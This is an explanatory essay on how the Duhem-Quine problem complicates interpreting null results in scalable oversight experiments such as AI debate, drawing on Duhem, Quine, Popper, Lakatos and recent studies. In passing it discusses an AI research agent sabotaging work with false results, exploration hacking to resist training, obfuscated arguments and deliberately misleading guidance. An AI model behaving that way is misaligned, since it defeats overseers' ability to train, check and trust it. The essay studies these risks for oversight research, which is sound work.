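# Auxiliary hypotheses and the Duhem-Quine problem in scalable oversight experiments

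## What a failed oversight experiment leaves undecided

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Ordinary training relies on someone who can show a model how to do a task, or at least grade its attempts. For example, few people could control a robot's joints through a backflip, but most can see whether the robot landed one. Both methods fail when the work is too hard to grade, such as when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the grader to spot. Researchers have proposed several protocols for this situation, and they usually test a protocol by checking whether a poorly informed judge gets more answers right with it than without it.

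When an oversight protocol does not improve the judge's performance, it is hard to say what failed, because the result also depends on the particular models, judge, questions and rules used in the experiment. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

### Debate, consultancy and decomposition

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, illustrated this with a choice of vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing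 left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge only has to follow the one line of argument on which the two sides disagree, rather than survey everything that bears on the choice.

In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. Experimenters often assign the adviser's answer at random, so that it is wrong about half the time. In the vacation example, the judge might hear an excellent argument for Bali and nothing about passports. Consultancy is the usual comparison for debate because it removes only the opponent, and the judge still gets help from a knowledgeable model.

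Decomposition splits a hard question into parts easy enough for a limited judge or worker, then assembles the answer from the answers to those parts. For example, a worker who can compare only two destinations at a time can find the best of eight by making four comparisons, then two between the winners, then one between the last two. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a version that the research organisation Ought named "factored cognition", in which a person breaks a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. Irving and colleagues came to debate while trying to understand amplification, a related scheme in which a human answers questions by combining the model's answers to subquestions, and the model is then trained on the human's answers. They thought the two schemes made similar demands on people, since debate requires lying to be harder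 than arguing against a lie, and amplification requires it to be harder than questioning one. Most of the logic below therefore also applies to decomposition.

### What the 2018 proposal claimed

In the game that Irving and colleagues described, two agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this is true, both agents will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy. They also hoped that training could get close to this equilibrium, and that the resulting agents would be about as capable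 as agents trained with no safety measures.

"AI Safety via Debate" proposes debate as a training method. Copies of a model debate each other many times, the judge's verdicts supply the reward, and the model should learn to give honest answers because honest answers win. After training, the agents can state their answers without debating them. Prompting an existing model to defend an answer and showing the transcript to a judge takes much less work, but it is unclear how much such an experiment bears on the original proposal.

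*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that discusses debate among other schemes, restates debate's central assumption as telling the truth being easier for the agent than lying. It then asks whether this holds outside easily checked facts, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. If the assumption holds only for easily checked facts, that would count against the core idea, but inaccurate judging might mean only that the experimenter needs better judges.

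### The logic of a null result

Suppose a team recruits judges with no legal training to answer 400 two-option questions about contract law. The judges answer 200 of the questions alone and get 70 per cent right. For the other 200, they first read a debate between two language models prompted to argue for opposite answers, and they get 71 per cent right. The team had predicted a clear gain. This example is hypothetical, but early experiments on reading comprehension had similar results.

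Write H for the core idea, that debate lets a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. Write O for the observation the team expected, a clear gain in accuracy. H does not imply O unaided. The team also needs a number of auxiliary hypotheses, A₁ to Aₙ, so the argument runs as follows:

Suppose the hypothesis under test, H, and the auxiliary hypotheses A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ together imply a result O. If O is false, then at least one of H, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ is false.

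The inference is valid, and it stops there. For the contract-law study the auxiliaries include at least these six:

1. **The debaters can argue well.** The honest one has to find the weak point in its opponent's case and explain it briefly. Irving and colleagues assumed debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger liar might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute.
2. **The judge can follow the argument.** Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who must settle a dispute over Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 of a proof while knowing almost none of the words in it. In principle the debaters can narrow the dispute to one small inference that the judge can check. The authors expected this to leave readers uneasy. They also worried that people simply believe arguments for what they already think.
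3. **The task leaves room to improve.** If the models themselves know the right answer to only 72 per cent of the questions, they have very little to pass on.
4. **The rules reward honesty.** A limit on length, an order of speaking or an instruction to the judge may favour whoever has the more plausible falsehood.
5. **The comparison is fair.** Judges who worked alone with half an hour and a search engine had help that judges reading a transcript for five minutes did not.
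6. **There are enough data to see an effect.** With 200 questions in each half, chance can shift the difference between two scores near 70 per cent by about nine points in either direction (a 95 per cent interval). A true gain of five points would easily disappear in that. For a four-in-five chance of detecting it, the team would need roughly 1,250 questions in each half.

Together with H, that makes seven statements, which can be true or false in 128 combinations. The null result excludes only the combination in which all seven are true. H is true in 63 of the remaining 127. These combinations are not equally likely, but any judgement about which are more likely has to be based on something other than the null result.

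The one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran shows how much a result can depend on a single auxiliary. Two computer players saw an image of a handwritten digit. The judge, a small neural network, saw only the few pixels that the players chose to reveal. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge named the digit correctly 48.2 per cent of the time when it saw four random pixels. With debate, the honest player won 85.2 per cent of games, averaged over who moved first. That figure depends on a rule that the liar must name its false digit in advance and stick to it. Without the rule, an honest player who moved first won only 51.0 per cent of games, barely above the judge's accuracy with random pixels.

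Someone who saw only that last number might have concluded that debate has almost no effect. Irving and colleagues could trace the difference to the rule because they had played the game both ways with the same images and judge. The contract-law study can't make that comparison because it has only one result, from one version.

The assumption that the rules reward honesty doesn't quite fit on the list, because it is close to what Irving and colleagues claimed about their game. If the core idea is that *this* game favours the truth, then a failure of the rules is a failure of the core idea. But if the core idea is that *some* game of this kind favours the truth, then the rules are an auxiliary that a defender can replace. Logic doesn't determine which version is the core idea, and a defender who chooses only after seeing the result will be tempted to pick the one that survives it.

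Irving and colleagues include several of these conditions in their 2018 paper, where they list reasons to worry about their own proposal. Someone who cites a weak judge after a failure is therefore not inventing the excuse on the spot. But a condition stated without a number can be used to explain away many failures. Irving and colleagues argue from their theory that there is some threshold of judging ability above which only the models' capacity limits debate, but they leave open whether humans are above it.

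### Duhem's claim and Quine's

Duhem set out this problem for physics in 1906. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he describes how the physicist Otto Wiener tried to refute F. E. Neumann's hypothesis about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. If Neumann was right, a certain arrangement of beams should have produced alternating dark and light bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed, among much else, that the mean kinetic energy of the vibration measures the intensity of the light. Henri Poincaré pointed out that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by assuming instead that potential energy measures the intensity.

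Duhem concluded that a physicist can never test a hypothesis in isolation, only a group of them, and that a failed prediction shows only that something in the group is wrong. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot take a patient apart the way a watchmaker takes apart a stopped watch to examine each wheel, and so has to infer the source of the illness from symptoms that affect the whole body.

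Duhem also denied that physics has crucial experiments, which would settle for good which of two hypotheses is true. The standard example was Foucault's finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air, when Newton's particle theory implied the opposite. Duhem held that this refuted Newton's system of optics as a whole but didn't show that the error lay in the idea of light as particles. Even if an experiment did refute one hypothesis, it would not prove the other, because nobody can be sure of having listed every possible hypothesis. It would be a similar mistake to treat a trial of debate against consultancy as decisive. If consultancy wins, the trial shows only that it did better with these models, this judge and these instructions.

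Duhem restricted his claim to physics. A physiologist who wants to know what a nerve root does can cut it and watch which movements stop, and Duhem thought the logic of testing was simple in such cases. He conceded, though, that physiologists who use a thermometer or a galvanometer assume the theories behind those instruments. The philosopher of science Donald Gillies thinks Duhem was right to restrict the claim but drew the line in the wrong place. In *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, Gillies (1995) notes that some laws of physics can be tested without auxiliary hypotheses. For example, enough observed positions of a planet that do not lie on an ellipse would refute Kepler's first law. He adds that some hypotheses in physiology surely do need auxiliaries.

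Oversight experiments need auxiliary hypotheses. The judge is the measuring instrument, since the experimenter learns how useful a debate is only through the judge's verdicts, and no well-tested theory explains how that instrument behaves. Wiener's assumptions, by contrast, were supported by the accepted optics of his day.

Quine (1951) went much further than Duhem. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* pictures all our beliefs as one fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When experience conflicts with the fabric, we must revise something, but we have wide latitude over what. "Any statement can be held true come what may", he wrote, provided we make drastic enough changes elsewhere. We could plead hallucination, or even amend the laws of logic. By the same reasoning, any statement can be revised. The two arguments were independent despite the shared label "Duhem-Quine". According to *Underdetermination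 in Science*, a survey chapter, Quine learned of Duhem's work only after he had first published the essay.

Ariew (1984), in *The Duhem Thesis*, separates two claims that go by that name. One is that experience cannot refute a single hypothesis in isolation. The other is that we can always keep a chosen hypothesis by adjusting something else. Duhem held only the first. He thought a scientist might try to save a hypothesis and fail.

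Adolf Grünbaum attacked the claim that we can always keep a hypothesis, although he named Duhem as his target. Suppose a hypothesis H and auxiliaries A predicted O, but experimenters observed O′ instead. To save H, its defender needs revised auxiliaries R such that H and R together imply O′. In *The Duhemian Argument* (1959), Grünbaum points out that logic does not guarantee that any such R exists, unless we allow trivial ones, so the defender has to produce it in each case. In a letter to Grünbaum that Ariew quotes, Quine called the objection persuasive and said that the thesis, as he had used it, was probably trivial.

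Grünbaum's objection is useful in the contract-law study. "The judges couldn't follow the debates" is a real candidate for R, because judges who got nothing from the transcripts and fell back on their own opinions would score about what they scored alone, as these judges did. But suppose the judges had scored 60 per cent with the debates, ten points below their score without them. Incomprehension alone does not predict that drop. The defender would need a different R, perhaps that the dishonest debaters were systematically more persuasive, and this comes close to denying H. "Something must have been wrong with the set-up" would fit any result, so it is the kind of trivial rescue that Grünbaum excludes.

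Null results are hard to interpret whether or not Quine's claim is right, because the weaker claim is enough to cause the difficulty. If even two hypotheses could plausibly be at fault, the result doesn't settle which one is, and the contract-law study has seven that a reasonable person might doubt. The difficulty arises without anyone pleading hallucination or doubting the whole of science. Gillies observes that the astronomers who worked on the orbit of Uranus relied on many assumptions, but not on the assumption that bees make honey from nectar.

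The same astronomers show that the weaker claim causes trouble in practice. Uranus did not move as Newton's theory and its auxiliaries implied. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier blamed the auxiliary about the number of planets and calculated where an extra one would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of the spot. Mercury's orbit was off too, by about 41 seconds of arc per century. Le Verrier tried the same remedy and proposed a planet, Vulcan, closer to the sun. No one could find it. The error lay in Newton's theory after all, and in 1915 Einstein's replacement for it yielded a figure of about 43 seconds. Beforehand the two cases looked alike. (The philosopher Imre Lakatos later proposed judging such rescues by whether they predict anything new.)

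Duhem left the choice to what he called good sense. The philosopher Milena Ivanova summarises his view as being that no rule can determine when a scientist should respond to a negative result radically and when conservatively. Gillies accepts this but calls it more a starting point than a solution. He adds that Duhem himself seems to have lacked good sense in physics, since he rejected both atomism and relativity.

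### A theorem, a claim about training and a claim about prompting

The debate literature contains at least three versions of H, which differ in strength, and a failed experiment can undermine one without affecting another.

The strongest form of the case for debate is a theorem about ideal players. Irving and colleagues compare debate with classes of problems in complexity theory. A judge working alone can handle only problems that are easy to solve, while one who checks a proposed answer can handle problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Each further round of objection and reply extends the range. By their Theorem 1, with polynomially many rounds and optimal play, a judge with limited computing time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes.

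Their example is counting primes. Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for one of the halves is also false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and so on. After about twenty splits they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. This lets a judge who could never examine a million numbers catch the false total with some addition and one test.

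The proof assumes judges who make no mistakes and players with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the assumption about the players by showing that, for problems with a suitable protocol, the player arguing for the correct answer can expect the larger payoff even when its own computing time is limited. No experiment with language models could refute either result. An experiment can at most suggest that real judges and models differ too much from those in the proofs for the results to matter in practice.

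In practice, Irving and colleagues cared about the claim that training models to win debates makes them honest and helps the judge. This claim depends on everything the theorem leaves out. Training has to find good play and stay there, and Irving and colleagues describe how it might not. Both agents could learn honesty and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one of them could go back to lying and win for a while. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) has a title that states a result in favour of the claim.

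The most modest version is that prompting existing models to argue opposite sides, without training them to do so, already helps a judge reach better verdicts. Irving and colleagues did not claim this, and the language models of 2018 were too weak for the claim to be worth making. But it is by far the cheapest version to test, and it is the version the contract-law study tested.

A null result with prompted models does not affect the theorem. It bears on the claim about training only if we add a further auxiliary hypothesis, that prompted models debate at least roughly as trained ones would. That hypothesis is disputable, but anyone who cites the study against the 2018 debate proposal relies on it. A null result with models trained thoroughly on the game would be much harder to dismiss, although a defender could still attribute it to the judge, the rules or the length of training.

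Successes with prompted models carry over to trained models no better than failures do. If prompted models help a judge on contract law, that is evidence about prompted models. It doesn't show that honesty would survive long training against the same judge, because training rewards a model for finding the judge's weaknesses and a single prompt does not. Some supporters may count prompted successes as evidence for the training proposal but dismiss prompted failures because the models weren't trained. They are then accepting the auxiliary hypothesis that links prompted and trained models when the results are favorable and rejecting it when they aren't.

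## Two readings of a failure: count it against the idea, or blame the test

After a null result, some researchers lower their opinion of debate, while others keep their opinion and plan a better experiment. Both responses are logically consistent with the result. Karl Popper gave the best argument for counting the failure against the idea. The case for blaming the test draws on Duhem and on the history of theories that recovered from early failures.

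### Popper's rule for changing an auxiliary

Popper accepted that a determined scientist can rescue any theory. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he lists four ways to do it: invent an auxiliary hypothesis for the occasion, change a definition, doubt the experimenter, or doubt the theorist who derived the prediction. He thought nobody could show that such a rescue involved a contradiction, so he proposed that scientists decide, as a rule of method, to refuse them all. He quotes the chemist Joseph Black, who had warned that adjusting the conditions "will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena".

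For auxiliary hypotheses, the policy becomes a rule. A new auxiliary is acceptable only if it makes the whole system more testable, so that the system rules out more possible observations than it did before. Popper's good example is Pauli's exclusion principle, by which no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state. His bad example is the proposal by Lorentz and Fitzgerald that moving bodies shrink slightly in the direction of motion. This explained why Michelson and Morley had found no sign of the earth's movement through the ether, and Popper thought it explained nothing else. (He later accepted Grünbaum's objection that the proposal was testable after all, though he still considered it less testable than relativity.)

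Suppose a defender of debate explains the null result in the contract-law study by saying that the judges couldn't follow the arguments. The defender is now making a weaker claim, that debate helps only judges who can follow the arguments, and hasn't said how to recognise them, so this explanation fails Popper's rule. If the defender adds that judges who pass a ten-question comprehension test on the transcripts will gain at least eight points, an experiment could show that the explanation is wrong.

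The rule matters more when an idea depends on many conditions. A defender of debate could blame the judges after one failure, the debaters after the next, and then the questions and the rules. Each excuse might be reasonable by itself. Together they would narrow the claim until it said only that debate works with able judges, strong debaters, suitable questions and the right rules, and no feasible experiment meets all four conditions. Feasible experiments could then no longer refute the idea, because it would imply nothing about their results.

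Popper thought that refuting a theory took a reproducible effect, not just a few stray observations. He also allowed some harmless excuses, such as attributing a measurement that nobody can repeat to error. If a software fault swapped the answer labels one afternoon, the team can discard that afternoon's data without weakening the theory. But when others can repeat an experiment, he wanted critics to accept it or answer it with a counter-experiment. Parrish and colleagues concluded from their reading-comprehension experiments that debate is not a helpful format. By Popper's standard, this put the burden on debate's defenders, who would have to find better judges and run the experiment, not just say that better judges would have done better.

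### The case for patience

Duhem imagined two physicists who face the same failed prediction. One keeps the fundamental hypotheses and adds corrections and causes of error until the theory fits. The other changes a fundamental hypothesis. Neither is being illogical, but Duhem thought good sense could still favour one. It may be hasty to overturn a large and orderly theory when a slight correction would do, or childish to keep propping up the "worm-eaten columns" of a building that is tottering everywhere.

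Duhem's example of good sense is Jean-Baptiste Biot, who for years defended the theory that light consists of particles. Biot kept adding hypotheses to it while Augustin Fresnel produced new experiments in favour of waves. Biot gave up the theory after Foucault measured the speed of light in water. Logic did not require him to, but Duhem thought holding out longer would have shown a lack of good sense.

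Duhem's appeal to good sense is wise but hard to use during a dispute, because, as he admitted, good sense is vague and each camp claims to have it. He also warned that vanity makes physicists too indulgent towards their own systems and too severe towards other people's. This warning applies to oversight research because the people who understand a protocol well enough to diagnose a failure are often the people who proposed it.

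The history of science gives a more concrete reason for patience, because theories that later succeeded have often failed their early tests. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearer stars should seem to shift against the more distant ones over the year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* recounts that astronomers saw no such shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory in 1543, because the shift was too small to measure until 1838. According to Lakatos's *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), Newton's theory of gravitation also started out "submerged in an ocean of counter-examples", many of which Newton's followers later turned into successes. Lakatos quotes Popper's 1940 concession that if scientists never held on to a theory under pressure, they would drop it before discovering its strength.

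These examples support patience, but they are poor evidence that any particular young theory is true. We remember Copernicus and Newton because their theories won, and few people write histories of the false theories that also failed their early tests. The Copernicans' excuse also had definite implications, which excuses in the debate literature often lack. More distant stars shift less, so each failed search implied a minimum distance to the stars. "The judges weren't good enough" implies nothing so definite unless someone says how good they were and how good they needed to be.

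Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 debate proposal, wrote in an online discussion that later oversight experiments had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem" of obfuscated arguments. These are false arguments whose flaw neither the honest debater nor the judge can feasibly locate. An experiment's power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and it depends on more than the number of participants. If a judge can settle every question by reading one quoted sentence, a dishonest debater has little opportunity to hide a flaw in a long argument, however many judges take part.

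A weak experiment can miss a real benefit, but Irving said these experiments had missed a flaw, so his remark does little to excuse debate's failures. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-five chance of exposing obfuscated arguments when they are a real danger. Four out of five such experiments will then find nothing wrong, and researchers may report that debate worked. A defender who dismisses null results because the tests were too weak must therefore also give up the reassurance from successful tests that were equally weak. Irving has urged colleagues to hold oversight experiments to a high standard of efficacy, which presumably means asking whether judges reliably reach the right answer, not just whether they do slightly better than a comparison group.

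### The confirmation-bias experiments

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, reported in *Confirmation bias*, in which simple oversight protocols failed to help human judges. They looked for the causes of their null results and said how far they thought the results generalized, so their study shows what it takes to justify blaming the test.

The first experiment had 192 participants from the online platform Prolific. Each participant answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They gave a first answer with a probability, questioned the language model GPT-3.5, and then answered again. Before questioning the model, half of them read two model-written arguments, one for each answer, in effect a one-turn debate. The experimenters chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly,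 answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly.

Participants began at about 55 per cent accuracy, close to guessing. After they talked to the model, accuracy rose to 69 per cent among those who had not read the arguments and 73 per cent among those who had. The planned comparisons showed no reliable benefit from the arguments. Neither group beat the model's own score of 75 per cent, and the group without arguments did significantly worse than the model. But when Recchia and colleagues looked only at questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly, the participants who had read both arguments were more accurate. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it is still interesting because a supervisor is most useful when the model is wrong.

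A defender of debate could blame the result on several weaknesses in the experiment. Participants spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and had no access to outside sources. The model was also inconsistent. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which the participant was right even though GPT-3.5's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model had argued for the correct answer.

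The second experiment dealt with these weaknesses. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a small version of the task, and paid them $17.50 a question. Over several weeks, each worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, with about 20 minutes of online research for each question. Everyone saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4. Its answers were right 75 per cent of the time, and participants knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half the participants also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, one suggestion was to look up the exact meaning of "klaku".

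The group with the research questions got 73 per cent right and the group without them got 74 per cent. Among the 67 participants in the first wave, those with the research questions did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared among the 39 in the second wave, who could take longer and earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

Participants also grew more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong, and the bonuses did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Some participants wrote in their explanations that they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and had concluded that it must be right.

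### How far the null results reach

In the AAAI-26 version of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". Such disclaimers are common and easy to make, but the design mostly supports this one. Neither experiment tested a debate with several turns or used models trained to argue. A list of research questions helps a judge very differently from an opponent who points out a specific error, so the list's failure is little evidence against debate.

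However, the second experiment was sensitive enough for its own purpose. Recchia and colleagues planned it to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a gain of four questions in 48. Their published figures imply a 95 per cent interval from roughly three points worse to one point better, so the research questions almost certainly gave these participants no large benefit on these 48 questions. The participants did have room to improve. A separate group of ten people using web searches and no AI also averaged 73 per cent, and two of them scored about 88 and 90 per cent, higher than anyone in the main experiment.

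Recchia and colleagues also checked one of their own explanations for the failure, that the guidance was poor. They asked experts to rate the suggested research questions for the twelve problems that GPT-4 had got wrong. The experts thought only 39 per cent of these suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, which gives the explanation some independent support. The researchers also suggest that the extra reading overloaded participants, but they did not measure that.

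The finding about confidence is harder to limit to these protocols. Under any protocol, including debate, a judge who knows or can guess what a model believes might favour that answer. Recchia and colleagues make this point but add that the bias might be weaker with better protocols or expert judges. Their design does not establish the cause. People who rely on a usually accurate adviser and then find evidence that seems to agree have some reason to become more confident. The judges may have read balanced evidence in a biased way, or the evidence they found may have been misleading. They did, however, move less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

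Recchia and colleagues examined an earlier success just as carefully. Bowman and colleagues (2022) had found that people who consulted a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions and found that people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model fewer messages, 4.5 on average against 5.6. This suggests that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy raises the score without anyone detecting the model's mistakes, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows. The success therefore depended on the auxiliary hypothesis that the people still knew things the model didn't. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on a second task, with questions about long stories.

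### Conditions of the test and conditions of use

Some auxiliaries that a defender might blame are incidental, because they concern conditions that belong only to the experiment. Examples are the use of GPT-4, when a company using such a protocol today would use a much stronger model, and a short time limit chosen to save money. Other auxiliaries are essential, because they concern conditions that would remain when people needed the method, such as human judges' biases and imperfect training.

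A method may still do its job if the experiment failed because of an incidental condition, but if the condition was essential, the defender can save the core idea only by giving up what made it useful. For example, a defender might say that a protocol was sound and failed only because the judges had confirmation bias. Since the protocol was supposed to help people, who have that bias, it does not work as needed even if the explanation is true.

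To sort the auxiliaries, it helps to have a list of what debate would need in practice. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, provide one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate to make it honest. The argument has four main claims:

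1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game.
2. Near that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a fixed limit.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The second claim depends on the judges. Buhl and colleagues distinguish random errors, which should average out over training, from systematic errors, which will not. Careless judging in a small study is therefore incidental if the errors lean in no particular direction, but a bias the judges share is essential, because training would reward the model for exploiting it. Better debaters would not remove such a bias. Buhl and colleagues compare debate to an imaginary process that explores every possible argument and counterargument and has judges rule on each line, and even that process can reach false conclusions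 if the judges are systematically wrong. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the most challenging parts of the safety case. They hope to improve it with better tools, a better choice of judges, or rules that let debaters block claims on which people tend to be wrong.

A problem with training can be incidental to the idea being tested or central to it. Many debate experiments prompt existing models without training them, which is incidental because the proposal was always to train them. The problem is more central if someone trains the debaters and they never learn to play well. One possible cause is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training will not reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to guarantee that this hasn't happened, and they call it a major gap in their argument. They also need a protocol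 in which obfuscated arguments do not win. A failure caused by either problem would be a failure in something their safety case requires.

Whether a condition is essential can depend on what people want from the protocol. The version of debate that Buhl and colleagues consider requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities assigned to parts of an argument do not reverse the conclusion. When a question lacks stability, the protocol gives no answer. The protocol therefore needs stability to be useful, but can be safe without it.

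The stakes matter in a similar way. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause and k is the number of decisions before the next round of training. If one bad decision costs at most £1,000 and a company retrains the model every 100 decisions, it can lose up to £100,000 between rounds. A large company might accept that. The same error rate would be unacceptable if a single decision could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems will be used only in low-stakes settings.

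Some excuses are hard to classify. A seven-minute limit is incidental, but some limit on the judge's time is part of the problem scalable oversight is meant to solve. The poor research questions in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment are also hard to classify. GPT-4 wrote them, and a newer model would probably write better ones. But the protocol asked a model to help people find its own mistakes, and a model that misunderstands a question may also misjudge what people should check. A dishonest model might give bad guidance on purpose. Better guidance from a stronger model would therefore be encouraging only if it stayed good on the questions the model got wrong.

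### True, dependable or worth pursuing

People who argue about a failed experiment may be answering different questions: whether the core idea is true, whether anyone may rely on this protocol now, or whether more work on it is worthwhile. The same result can bear on all three, but each requires a different standard of evidence.

We have to work out which hypothesis was at fault to decide whether the core idea is true, but often not to decide whether to rely on a protocol. If an AI company's trial of debate fails and nobody knows why, the company should not use it to supervise a dangerous system, even if the judges might have been to blame. The burden of proof is on those who want to use the protocol, so an untested auxiliary hypothesis counts against them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after its development. In established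 safety engineering, a safety case is a tool for reducing hazards throughout a system's life. Under that approach, engineers would also have to deal with a known weakness in the judges, whether or not it refuted the idea behind the protocol.

Whether to continue the research depends on its chance of success, but also on its cost, the importance of the problem and the alternatives. Buhl and colleagues treat this as a separate question from whether developers can rely on their argument. They conclude that developers cannot yet do so, because the argument "is not strong with current techniques", but they think further research is worthwhile. These views are consistent, since someone could expect many versions of debate to fail, as Wells and colleagues do, and still want to find out whether one works.

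People sometimes confuse whether to rely on a protocol now with whether to keep studying it. "It's too early to give up on debate" may be a good reason to fund another experiment, but it is no reason to trust a system that debate has trained. Likewise, a critic who shows that nobody should rely on a protocol today has not shown that researchers should stop working on it. Recchia and colleagues' second experiment is clear evidence against relying on that kind of guidance to make judges like these more accurate. It provides almost no evidence about whether debate works, but it gives researchers a good reason to study how judges respond when they already know the model's answer.

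Research can be worthwhile even if the idea behind it is false. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measured weights were not, and Prout blamed impurities in the samples, so his supporters had to find better ways to purify chemicals. By 1860 Jean Stas had concluded that the hypothesis had no foundation, while Jean Marignac accepted Stas's measurements but would not give up the hypothesis. Lakatos thought that the work on purification would have had merit even if Stas had been right. Similarly, research on why judges accept false arguments could be valuable even if debate turned out not to work, because any protocol that relies on human judgement could use the results.

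## Lakatos's test: does the rescue predict anything new?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted to keep some of Popper's strictness without condemning the scientists who held on to Newton's theory through its early failures. He proposed judging the changes people make to a theory over the years, rather than the theory at the moment it fails a test. He gave the fullest account in a 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*.

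### The hard core and the protective belt

Lakatos appraises research programmes, which are sequences of theories that share a hard core of central claims. The hard core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. To predict what will appear in the night sky, an astronomer also needs auxiliary hypotheses about the number of planets, their masses and positions, and how the atmosphere bends light. Lakatos calls these hypotheses the protective belt.

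People who work in the programme decide in advance to blame the belt when a prediction fails. Lakatos calls this decision the programme's negative heuristic. The core is irrefutable only because they have made this decision, and they can reverse it.

A good programme also has a positive heuristic, a rough plan for improving the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed, point-like sun. He knew this was wrong, because by his own third law the planet must also pull on the sun. So he let both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, turned the points into balls, set the balls spinning, and let the planets pull on one another. Most of these changes addressed difficulties in the theory rather than awkward observations. Newton expected his early versions to fail and knew roughly what he would do next.

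In debate research, the core is the claim about debate itself, and the belt includes the auxiliary hypotheses from the contract-law study. The theory has developed a little like Newton's, moving from players with unlimited computing power to more realistic ones. A similar plan for experiments would set out which assumption to change first after a null result and how that change should affect the judges' scores.

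### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Lakatos describes an imaginary physicist who believes in Newton's theory. A newly discovered planet strays from its calculated path, and the physicist blames the pull of a second planet that nobody has seen. He works out where it must be and asks for a grant to build a bigger telescope. The telescope shows nothing, so he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet and asks for a satellite to look for it. The satellite detects no cloud, so he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. A second satellite detects no field either.

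Each of these excuses made a testable prediction, since observers could have found the planet, the cloud or the field, but none of the predictions came true. Lakatos therefore asks both whether a change predicts something new and whether the prediction comes true.

Lakatos's definitions apply to a series of theories, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Each new theory changes the auxiliary hypotheses to account for a result that conflicted with the previous theory, and must keep that theory's unrefuted content.

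- The series is **theoretically progressive** if each new theory predicts some novel fact, one that earlier knowledge made improbable or even ruled out.
- It is **empirically progressive** if observations also confirm some of these novel predictions.
- It is **progressive** if it is both, and **degenerating** if it is not.

Lakatos requires a new prediction at every step, but a confirmed one only now and then. A programme can therefore go through a run of failed predictions and still be progressive over a longer period.

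In the contract-law study, T₁ was the claim that debate gives judges with no legal training a clear gain on such questions, and the study found no gain. A defender might blame the judges and propose T₂, which adds that judges who pass a comprehension test will gain at least eight points. If those judges gain nothing, T₂ has made a new prediction, but a false one. The defender might then blame the debaters and propose T₃, that debate helps when the honest debater finds the weak point in its opponent's case. T₃ predicts that judges will do better with debate than with a consultant on those questions, but not on the rest. If a new experiment confirms this, the series has made progress despite the failure of T₂.

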